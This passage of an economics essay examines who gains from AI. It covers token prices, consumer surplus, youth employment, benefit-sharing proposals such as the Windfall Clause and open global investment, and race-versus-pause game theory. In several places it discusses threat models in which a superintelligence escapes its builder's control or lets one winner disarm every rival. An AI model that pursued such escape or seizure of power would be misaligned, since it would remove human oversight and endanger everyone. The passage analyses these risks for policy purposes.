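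Those prices are per token, the small unit of text by which developers measure use. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may work for hours, so a single task can use many more tokens. Suppose a model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 10,000 tokens for a task, which costs 10 cents. If a newer model charges 90 percent less, or $1 per million, but uses 200,000 tokens, the same task costs 20 cents, twice as much as before.

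*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing the cost of running a whole test. The cost of reaching a given score still fell five- to tenfold each year. So users are getting the same work for much less, although this fall is smaller than the fall in token prices. Many spend more anyway, because they choose the newest model or give it harder work. A customer who pays twice as much for a correct answer instead of a wrong one may still be better off.

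In August 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal that generative AI produced roughly $97 billion in consumer surplus for Americans in 2024. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, then multiplied the average answer of $98 by about 82 million users and twelve months. AI companies' American revenue from these products was about $7 billion. On these figures, users received more than 90 percent of the combined surplus and revenue.

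That is close to what one would expect from Nordhaus, and it favours the view that most people gain. But the estimate is rough, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and many would find a substitute within a month. It also covers only the United States, where people can afford to put a high price on their time.

Investors paid for part of the users' gain. Anthropic's revenue covered about 36 percent of its operating costs in 2025. Some of the rest went to research on future models, but customers would have had to pay much more for the company to break even that year.

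### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found the clearest sign of harm to workers. They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare people aged 22 to 25 in jobs where AI can do the largest share of the work, such as programming and customer service, with people of the same age in jobs where it can do less. Comparing workers within the same firm helps rule out the possibility that the whole firm was shrinking.

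Their first version, in August 2025, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others since late 2022. The August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent. A gap can also grow when employers hire fewer graduates or when other occupations expand, so this doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. The first version found that older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs, and the update found no widespread displacement.

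Other causes could explain part of the gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found a gap when they left those companies out. That weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because higher interest rates can also affect office jobs in other industries.

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. That finding is compatible with a large change among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, because they are such a small part of the workforce that the change would hardly move the national figures.

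Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, studied 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI. They linked a survey of AI use to official records of pay and hours, and found almost no effect on either by the end of 2024. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but only 3 to 7 percent of the value of that time showed up in their pay. The rest may have gone to employers or customers, or workers may have spent the saved time on other tasks or breaks.

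Workers as a group have therefore neither lost nor gained much. The 19 percent gap fits the view that owners gain at workers' expense, but it concerns one age group in some jobs, and the Danish results are from before capable coding agents were common. The evidence for that view would be stronger if experienced workers in the same occupations began to lose ground.

### Countries and free models

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in the paper's dataset and China 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also measure where the computers are, not who owns them. An American company with a data centre in Brazil pays for local land and electricity, and perhaps some local tax, but the profit goes to its shareholders.

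Some governments want computing power within their own borders so that they depend less on foreign companies. Nvidia lists national projects in Japan and South Korea among its achievements for the July quarter. These projects give a country more control over its systems, but the country still pays Nvidia's margin.

Countries can avoid paying American developers much more easily, because anyone can download and run open-weight models, and several of the best come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. It separately estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

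A developer can earn less from a model if a free equivalent appears soon after its release. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the developer charges $10 for a job that costs $2 to run. The developer needs to sell 125 million jobs to recover the training cost. If a free equivalent appears after three months, other companies can offer the same job for little more than $2, so the developer has to make those sales within three months. A one-year lead would give it four times as long. Many customers will pay extra for better security or to avoid changing suppliers, but few will pay five times as much for long.

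Free models support the view that the gains spread, and they weaken the claim that the first country to build something keeps the benefits. A company in Kenya can use a model nearly as good as the best American one from a few months ago, but it still needs hardware to run it on. Free models do little to lower chip prices and may even raise them, since more people want to use AI when it is cheaper, so Nvidia has good reason to publish open models of its own.

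### When competition passes the gains on

The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton explain why the number of AI suppliers might shrink. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise their work, AI has high fixed costs, becomes more useful as more people use it, and favours the companies with the most data. If two developers each spend $10 billion on training and then cut their prices to the cost of running the model, neither can recover that money. One may then quit, letting the other raise its price.

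Training costs could concentrate the gains further. Korinek wrote in 2024 that a single training run might cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continued. Very few companies could pay that, and a company that did would be unlikely to give the model away.

Athey and Scott Morton find that AI can make a country more productive and still leave it worse off if a foreign monopoly supplies the AI. In a made-up example, a country's call-centre workers earn $20 an hour and could earn $12 elsewhere, and a foreign AI can do the work for $2 an hour. If competition brings the AI's price down to $2, employers save $18 for each hour of work and the displaced worker loses $8, so the country gains $10. If a monopoly charges $19, employers save only $1 and the worker still loses $8, so the country loses $7.

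In this example the country gains only when the AI's price is below $12, the wage the worker can earn elsewhere. The country's loss also depends on wages being slow to change. The worker would rather accept $18 than be replaced by a machine at $19. If she could do so in time, her employer would have no reason to buy the machine. She would still lose $2 an hour, but the money would stay in the country.

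Competition currently protects most users. Several developers sell similar models, and free models limit what they can charge. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so they can bargain for lower prices by threatening to leave. But Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns part of it, which may weaken Google's incentive to undercut Anthropic. Chip companies make most of the profit and face less competition.

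### Why a superintelligence could change the pattern

| Who gains now | View this favours | How superintelligence could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and its shareholders gain most in actual profit | A few owners gain most | AI could design rival chips, and energy or land could become scarcer than chips |
| Developers' owners gain on paper | A few owners gain most, if the profits arrive | A lasting lead could turn expected profits into rent |
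| Users get cheaper capability | Most people gain | Developers could keep the best systems for themselves |
| Workers see little change, except some of the young | Neither strongly | Machines could do nearly every job |
| Other countries get good models within months | Most people gain, and being first matters less | The same few months could become a huge lead |

Today's developers sell their models because their customers know more about how to use them. A drug company, for example, has laboratories, patients for its trials and people who understand both. A developer with a superintelligence might not need the drug company, and could earn more by designing drugs itself and selling them at a monopoly price. Users would then pay for the drug rather than for cheap intelligence, and much of the surplus they now get would go to the developer.

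A lag of three months is short because AI research still depends partly on human researchers. If AI made that research ten times faster, a rival three months behind would lack progress that now takes two and a half years. Anthropic is trying to make this happen. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus describes AI that improves AI as central to the company's business and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic succeeds, its customers will be less able to rely on free models to keep its prices down.

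The consumers in Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey also had incomes, mostly from work. AI has so far done only parts of people's jobs, so labour is still scarce enough to earn a good wage. If that scarcity ended, as Korinek expects, many of these consumers would need another source of income to benefit from cheap AI.

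## Promises and schemes to share the gains

If superintelligence made most people's work nearly worthless, the owners of the machines could support everyone else at little cost to themselves. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the owners would owe people this support, because everyone on Earth shares the danger from superintelligence.

### Compensation for a risk nobody agreed to

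One paper gives the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, it will kill her too, so the paper concludes that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. It generalises this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people whom someone else's project puts at risk, especially if the harm would kill them and so make later compensation impossible.

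Suppose launching a superintelligence carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, and a life is valued at $1 million, far less than the roughly $13 million that American regulators use. The builder would then owe each person $10,000 for the risk, or about $80 trillion in all, which is more than two-thirds of what the world now produces in a year. No company could pay that before a launch. It could instead promise people a share of the gains, which they would collect only if they survived. But unlike a worker offered a dangerous job on those terms, they couldn't refuse the risk.

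Bostrom and colleagues also give a selfish reason to share. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, and an extra million dollars matters less to a billionaire than to a poor person, so most people would benefit from agreeing in advance to split the gains, much as they benefit from insuring their houses. This argument was more persuasive in 2016 than it is now, because a handful of companies lead the field and the likely winners have less reason to insure against losing.

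Sharing would also get cheaper as the world got richer. If the world economy doubled about six times, 5 percent of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare.

The main proposals differ in how the money would reach people:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | People anywhere, as the distributors decide | Profit above 0.1 percent of world output | Courts, as with any contract |
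| Low or varied prices | The developer's owners, who give up profit | Users | Each sale | Nobody, unless rivals or regulators force prices down |
| Open Global Investment | The company, to people who bought its shares | Shareholders in any country | A dividend or a sale of shares | Company law, perhaps with treaties |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | Every citizen | A regular date | The government that pays it |
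| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers or companies, which supply the assets | Every citizen | One transfer, then dividends | Courts that protect property |
| Benefit-sharing between states | Leading countries or their companies | Other countries | Whatever the countries agree | No authority above the countries |

### The Windfall Clause

A windfall is profit from advanced AI large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a contract, before any of them expects a windfall, to give part of it away. The rates work like income tax brackets. A company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

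"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

That is more than twice what rich governments now give in foreign aid, so it could do a lot of good if the distributors spent it on the poor. Divided equally among ten billion people, it comes to about $49 each per year. If the payments continued forever, they would be worth about $490 a person at a discount rate of 10 percent, far short of the $10,000 in the earlier example. The share given away rises with profits, and a company whose profits equalled half of world output would give away about 44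 percent of them.

Signing early costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of the promise at $649 million in present value for a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060. That amount is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash that year. They think American directors could lawfully sign, since courts judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it. They compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options looked reasonable at the time and later made him $5.3 billion before tax.

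But a company with a 50 percent chance of the windfall would face an expected cost fifty times as high, about $32 billion, and its directors would find the promise much harder to defend. The period when companies can make this promise cheaply may be ending. At its October rate, Nvidia makes an operating profit of about $310 billion a year, which is already more than 0.1 percent of world output. If it had signed, it would owe roughly $2 billion a year.

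Many people would rather have governments tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, and say the clause could excuse a company if taxes and the clause together became too heavy a burden. They prefer to start with the clause because it requires persuading a few companies instead of a majority of voters, and because it can send money abroad, which most taxes don't. They also worry that companies would dodge it, for example by booking profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed. Careful drafting could close some of these gaps, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a contract alone can stop a company determined to break it.

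### Lower prices instead of larger donations

A developer could also share the gains by charging less. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, find that this does more good than extracting large profits, and that a developer can help the poor further by charging them less than the rich.

Suppose an AI diagnosis costs $2 to run and is worth $20 to a clinic in London and $5 to a clinic in Nairobi. If the developer has to set a single price, it earns most by charging $20. It makes $18 from the London clinic, and the Nairobi clinic goes without. Giving away the $18 doesn't increase the total gain. At a price of $2, both clinics buy, and their combined gain is $21. The developer could do better still by charging London $20 and Nairobi $2, which keeps the total gain at $21 and leaves it $18 to give away, but it would have to stop the London clinic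 from buying through the Nairobi one.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out how far a monopolist with a social conscience should cut its price. Their rule is:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of serving one more customer, and ε measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises. M is 1 for a company that wants only profit and 0 for one that wants only the largest total benefit. If MC is $2 and ε is 2, a company with M = 1 charges $4, one with M = 0.5 charges about $2.67, and one with M = 0 charges $2.

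But cheaper AI also replaces workers faster. Lehr and Restrepo considered 525 American jobs, assuming that an AI could do each one at half the cost. For every job, the benefit of a lower price far exceeded the harm from a less equal distribution of income. In their model, a company that cared mainly about avoiding disruption should charge more than the profit-maximising price at first, while workers find other jobs. They oppose taxing AI to protect workers when its supplier is a monopoly, because the monopoly's high price already slows the use of AI. Their model leaves out any risk of catastrophe. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.

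Low prices help people immediately, without asking them to trust a promise about 2060. But they don't help someone with no money, and the developer can raise them at any time. A developer that sells at cost also has no profit to spend on safety research. Schnidman and Korinek warn that market competition would provide too little safety, so a developer that wants to benefit everyone has to pay for more safety than the market demands.

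### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting people everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Some shares might carry one vote and others a thousand, with the thousand-vote shares reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

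Bostrom compares open investment with an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He puts the Gini coefficient for such a project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, and estimates that the coefficient for share ownership around the world is between 0.90 and 0.92. Open investment is therefore a little more equal, but most people would own almost nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests that charities, religious organisations and national funds could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

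The share price is another difficulty. Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares since the company went public in November, which brings the world closer to Bostrom's model. But new investors buy at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and the earlier owners keep the gains up to that point. If the company became a hundred times more valuable, a farmer who could spare $100 for shares, and who never had to sell them after a bad harvest, would have $10,000.

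### Income or capital

A government that taxed the windfall could pay everyone an income or give everyone some of the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the options by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces the money. With universal basic income, they have only their votes. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns the shares, gives them somewhat more control, because the state can vote as a shareholder and still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares, and the dividends don't pass through the government.

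A state could, for example, pay each citizen $10,000 a year or give her $200,000 of shares that yield 5 percent. Both provide the same income at first. A later government could end the cash payments in its next budget, but to take the shares it would have to confiscate property from millions of people.

People who distrust basic income fear that it would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needed its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Every rich country supports the old and disabled, many of whom do no paid work, and it isn't inevitable that such payments will stop. But today's workers vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and that source of support may not last.

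Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out shares instead of cash that people could use to buy shares themselves: many people would save too little, widely held capital protects everyone from domination by a few owners, and a large fund can make investments closed to small savers. People could also lose whatever they received. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers built up large holdings. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling, which would prevent this but would also trap people in shares they no longer trusted.

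They also describe a version in which each citizen owns actual equipment and can switch it off, much as workers can strike. They admit this may sound "cartoonish", and switching off equipment that ran a hospital would be dangerous. But owning equipment could give a person much more power than a monthly payment does.

### Sharing between countries

A national income or share scheme leaves out people in other countries, who may need help most. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse poorer countries' gains from half a century of trade. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, discuss efforts to give such countries access to AI or the wealth it creates.

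The precedents are discouraging. Poor countries have supplied genetic material for medical research under several international agreements but have usually not received the resulting products. The United Nations called for the exploration of space to benefit all humankind, but most countries have gained little from it. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI to be harder to share, since governments treat it as a matter of national security and private companies own most of it. Many countries also lack the electricity and trained people to use it, and there are no agreed rules for access. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that America or China might share AI mainly to win allies, which would leave the recipients dependent on the supplier.

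Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India could bargain for better terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. That could work while AI companies need customers. But a developer that could earn more from its own drugs and factories would lose less by leaving India, so India should bargain now.

Countries could also own the developer jointly. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, a consortium that built a global satellite network. Intelsat's member countries held shares, and their votes depended on how much they invested and how much they used the system. Forethought wants the AGI project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a competitor. Bostrom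 thinks an international project would be slow to negotiate and hard to protect from spies. He also wants private shareholders, because rich and powerful people would defend a company they had invested in.

### What happened to earlier promises

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. From 2019 its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That October OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives*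 (2026).

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had let investors take $1 trillion in all. If the company were worth $500 billion, the non-profit would have had nothing under the caps and would have $130 billion under the new arrangement. If it were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have had $9 trillion and would now have $2.6 trillion. The caps were worth most if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which is when the rest of the world would most need a share. The non-profit also has rights to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover part of the difference.

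EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's stake in OpenAI at $140.2 billion and its share rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. Together, these make it the largest charity in the US, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or $1 for every $4,000 it held. That is weak evidence of its intentions, because it had owned the shares for only two months and couldn't easily have sold them. In May 2026 it pledged $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI.

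Attempts to hold OpenAI to its original mission have had mixed results. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it over the change and lost because the time limit had passed, though his lawyer plans to appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). An ordinary person in a country such as Azerbaijan would find it harder to sue than Musk did.

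Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust gives the public no right to any profits. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would be about $120 billion at November's offer price. The founders would choose the recipients.

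In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the shares of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that a public fund would hold the shares, worth an estimated $7 trillion, and pay out 5 percent a year. That comes to a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money could go to housing and other public needs. The government would also get seats on the companies' boards.

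TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing, and it was still a proposal at the end of August. Congress's research service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Donald Trump has also considered public stakes in AI companies. His Treasury secretary wants to put the shares into savings accounts for children, and his commerce secretary prefers a national fund. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI was discussing a government stake with the administration in June. Neither side published any terms.

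Sanders's bill is what the foreign investors in Bostrom's proposal would fear. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes, so that people abroad will trust their shares. But those promises would also make it harder to tax the company later for the benefit of people who own no shares, and nobody has found a way to protect both groups fully.

### When the winner no longer needs anyone

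All these schemes depend on a winner keeping a promise when breaking it is easiest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military. It would then hand power back only if it chose to. A court could hardly collect a Windfall Clause payment from a company that no police force could challenge, and a poor country could not enforce a treaty against a superpower.

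The best reply is to transfer ownership before anyone has that much power. Existing shareholders don't need the winner to do anything new, whereas the Windfall Clause requires the winner to start making enormous payments. Bostrom adds that many shareholders would be politicians and business leaders, who would lose their own money in a seizure. A company could keep data centres in several countries so that its home government couldn't take them all. The centres might even run only while enough countries kept sending an approval code, so that if one country broke the agreement, the others could shut the centres down together.

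Tradable shares offer another protection. An owner who begins to doubt the company can sell some and buy farmland. This works only for those who sell early, since the price will drop once many people have the same doubts. But a falling price would at least be a warning to everyone else while governments could still act.

These defences are good against an ordinary government or a greedy board but weak against someone with a decisive advantage, who could ignore the share register and seize the data centres abroad. Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes people will have devised something better by the time it arrives.

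He also points out that sharing might take little generosity. If one owner ended up with a thousand galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, every person alive could have ten solar systems, and even a mostly selfish winner might do that. But he doubts that this prospect would reassure anyone beforehand. A government that fears for its survival won't stop racing because its rival might turn out to be kind, and sharing the prize can make coming second more bearable only if the likely losers believe it will happen.

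### If control is lost

If the builder loses control of a superintelligence, no scheme can pay out afterwards. The company that signed the clause would be unable to pay, and its shareholders would own part of a company that no longer controls anything. Supporters can fairly reply that this is an argument for safety rather than against sharing, since the promise still matters whenever the builder keeps control.

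The schemes differ in how much they deliver before anything goes wrong. A user who gets cheap medical advice this year has already benefited. Someone who owns shares may collect dividends for years, especially if people lose control slowly, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The Windfall Clause would pay nothing until profits were enormous, which might not happen until shortly before the danger was greatest, or even afterward.

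Wide ownership might also lower the risk. Bostrom suggests that if the danger became overwhelmingly clear, a rival country with a large stake in the leading project might give up its own project and rely on the leading one. The country's shareholder votes would also give it some say over safety. But the largest shareholders would have the most votes, and they stand to gain far more from success than the girl in Azerbaijan does. She would die just as they would if the project went catastrophically wrong, so they may vote for a risk that she would refuse.

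Paying people in advance would meet the objection more directly, and it fits the Risk Compensation Principle, which applies especially when the victims couldn't collect later. But giving $100 to everyone on Earth would cost over $800 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. On the earlier assumptions, $100 would compensate a person for a risk of one in 10,000.

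## When racing or pausing serves a country's own interest

A country has less reason to fear coming second if it will get a share of the gains whoever wins. Whether it should slow down also depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be, how far ahead it is, and what it expects its rival to do. Several researchers have built game-theory models that combine these judgements. The models assume that countries are purely selfish, so a pause comes out best only when it serves a country's own interest.

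### Why close rivals take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

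Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity plays the same role as the winner's advantage. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader has to keep its safety just low enough that overtaking doesn't pay, which gives:

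s = Δ / e

With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the race has an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 percent. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and so does giving them more information. In one version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If enmity is 1 and skill matters about as much as risk-taking, two such teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five have an 80 percent chance. If two teams can see each other's capability, their chance rises to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams would take every precaution if they knew no one's capability, but would run a 42 percent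 risk of disaster if they could see each other's.

The teams in this model can't agree to stop, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals who came to trust each other might agree to take more care than they otherwise would in the race.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In Katzke and Futerman's example, America builds a superintelligence because it prefers a 10 percent risk of losing control to a 20 percent risk that China builds one, an outcome it considers as bad as extinction. If America considered that outcome only 40 percent as bad, the 20 percent risk would be equivalent to an 8 percent risk of extinction, and waiting would be better. An agreement that cut China's chance to 5 percent would also make waiting better, even for an official who considers defeat as bad as extinction.

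Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each country would do if it trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that the familiar argument for racing ("we'd like to stop, but then they will build it") assumes a prisoner's dilemma.

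Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give illustrative payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, and Katzke and Futerman give some for the trust dilemma that they think is closer to the truth:

| What happens | This country's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | This country's payoff in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
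| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman print their payoffs in pairs (10,10; 2,0; 0,2; 1,1) without saying which country's payoff comes first. The usual convention puts the row player's first, but if so, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival raced, and there would be no dilemma. Their table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.

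In the trust dilemma, let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back has an average payoff of 10p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries could cooperate even when far from certain that the other will hold back, because racing is so much worse for both than joint restraint.

But the answer also depends on how bad it is to be the only country holding back. If that were worth −20 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 72 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. Supporters of racing who expect the loser to be conquered are claiming that this value is very low.

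### How bad must loss of control be?

Roussel and colleagues ask how much worse than defeat a country must consider a catastrophe before pausing is in its interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control is worth −C. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

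Who wins also depends on the capability gap between the countries and on technological uncertainty (σ), which makes the result less predictable. When σ is low, even a small advantage in capability or speed makes a country almost certain to win.

Suppose the countries are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both do the same thing, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the formula in Roussel and colleagues' appendix gives the racer an 82 percent chance of winning. The outcomes are then worth:

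| What happens | Value to this country | Value if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.6949 − 0.1226C | 0.08 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | −0.33 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.1824 − 0.1226C | −0.43 |

The first two rows show that a country should answer a pause with a pause if C is above about 1.6. The last two show that it should pause even against a racing rival if C is above about 8.9. With C at 5, the values have the same order as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

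Since defeat is worth 0, a C of 5 means that loss of control is five times as far below defeat as victory is above it. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and should race. One who thinks that life under a foreign power would be bad but bearable, and that extinction would end everything, could easily have a C above 9.

Roussel and colleagues name four situations, three of which occur in this example. If C is below 1.6, both countries race, which they call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect, which they call Safe Harmony.

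The remaining situation, Subversion, arises only when one country is clearly ahead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries did the same thing. The leader is better off pausing whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard is better off racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. It would respond to the leader's pause by pausing too only if C were above about 3.6. An American lead could therefore make America more careful and China less careful.

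A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of a safe win, so that W was 0.7, the two thresholds for equal countries would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty helps too, because a country gains less by cutting corners when it can't be sure this will win the race. Doubling σ to 0.2, with W back at 1, lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

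I would first question the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. Roussel and colleagues treat pausing as a temporary halt to make the technology safe, after which one of the countries still builds it. If a superintelligence built after a pause still had a 5 percent chance of escaping control, and the odds of winning stayed the same, the lower threshold for equal countries would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. Someone who doubts that any pause would be long enough to solve alignment should expect less benefit from pausing.

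Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, and they expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. An American president who faces an election within four years may care more about losing ground this year than about a catastrophe ten years from now.

They think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence. Founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so a government might do it with a C of 0.5.

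### What each view of the gains implies

The main views about who would gain from superintelligence correspond to different payoffs in these models.

| Belief | Payoffs | What a selfish actor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could control a superintelligence | Racing wins almost nothing | Pause if the rival does, and seek an agreement |
| The first country dominates, and defeat is as bad as extinction | W near 1, C near 0 | Race |
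| The first country dominates, but extinction is several times worse than defeat | W near 1, C between about 2 and 9 | Pause if it trusts the rival to pause |
| Most people gain whoever wins | W near 0 | Pause until the system is safe, even alone |
| A few owners take most of the gains | W near 1 for companies, near 0 for most citizens | Companies race, and most citizens prefer to wait |

The fourth row's advice to pause follows from Roussel and colleagues' assumption that waiting does no harm. If W is 0, a country benefits as much from its rival's superintelligence as from its own, so racing adds risk without any benefit. Bostrom would object that people die during the delay. His argument might shorten the pause, but it gives a country no reason to care about coming first.

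### Why a bigger catastrophe might deter nobody

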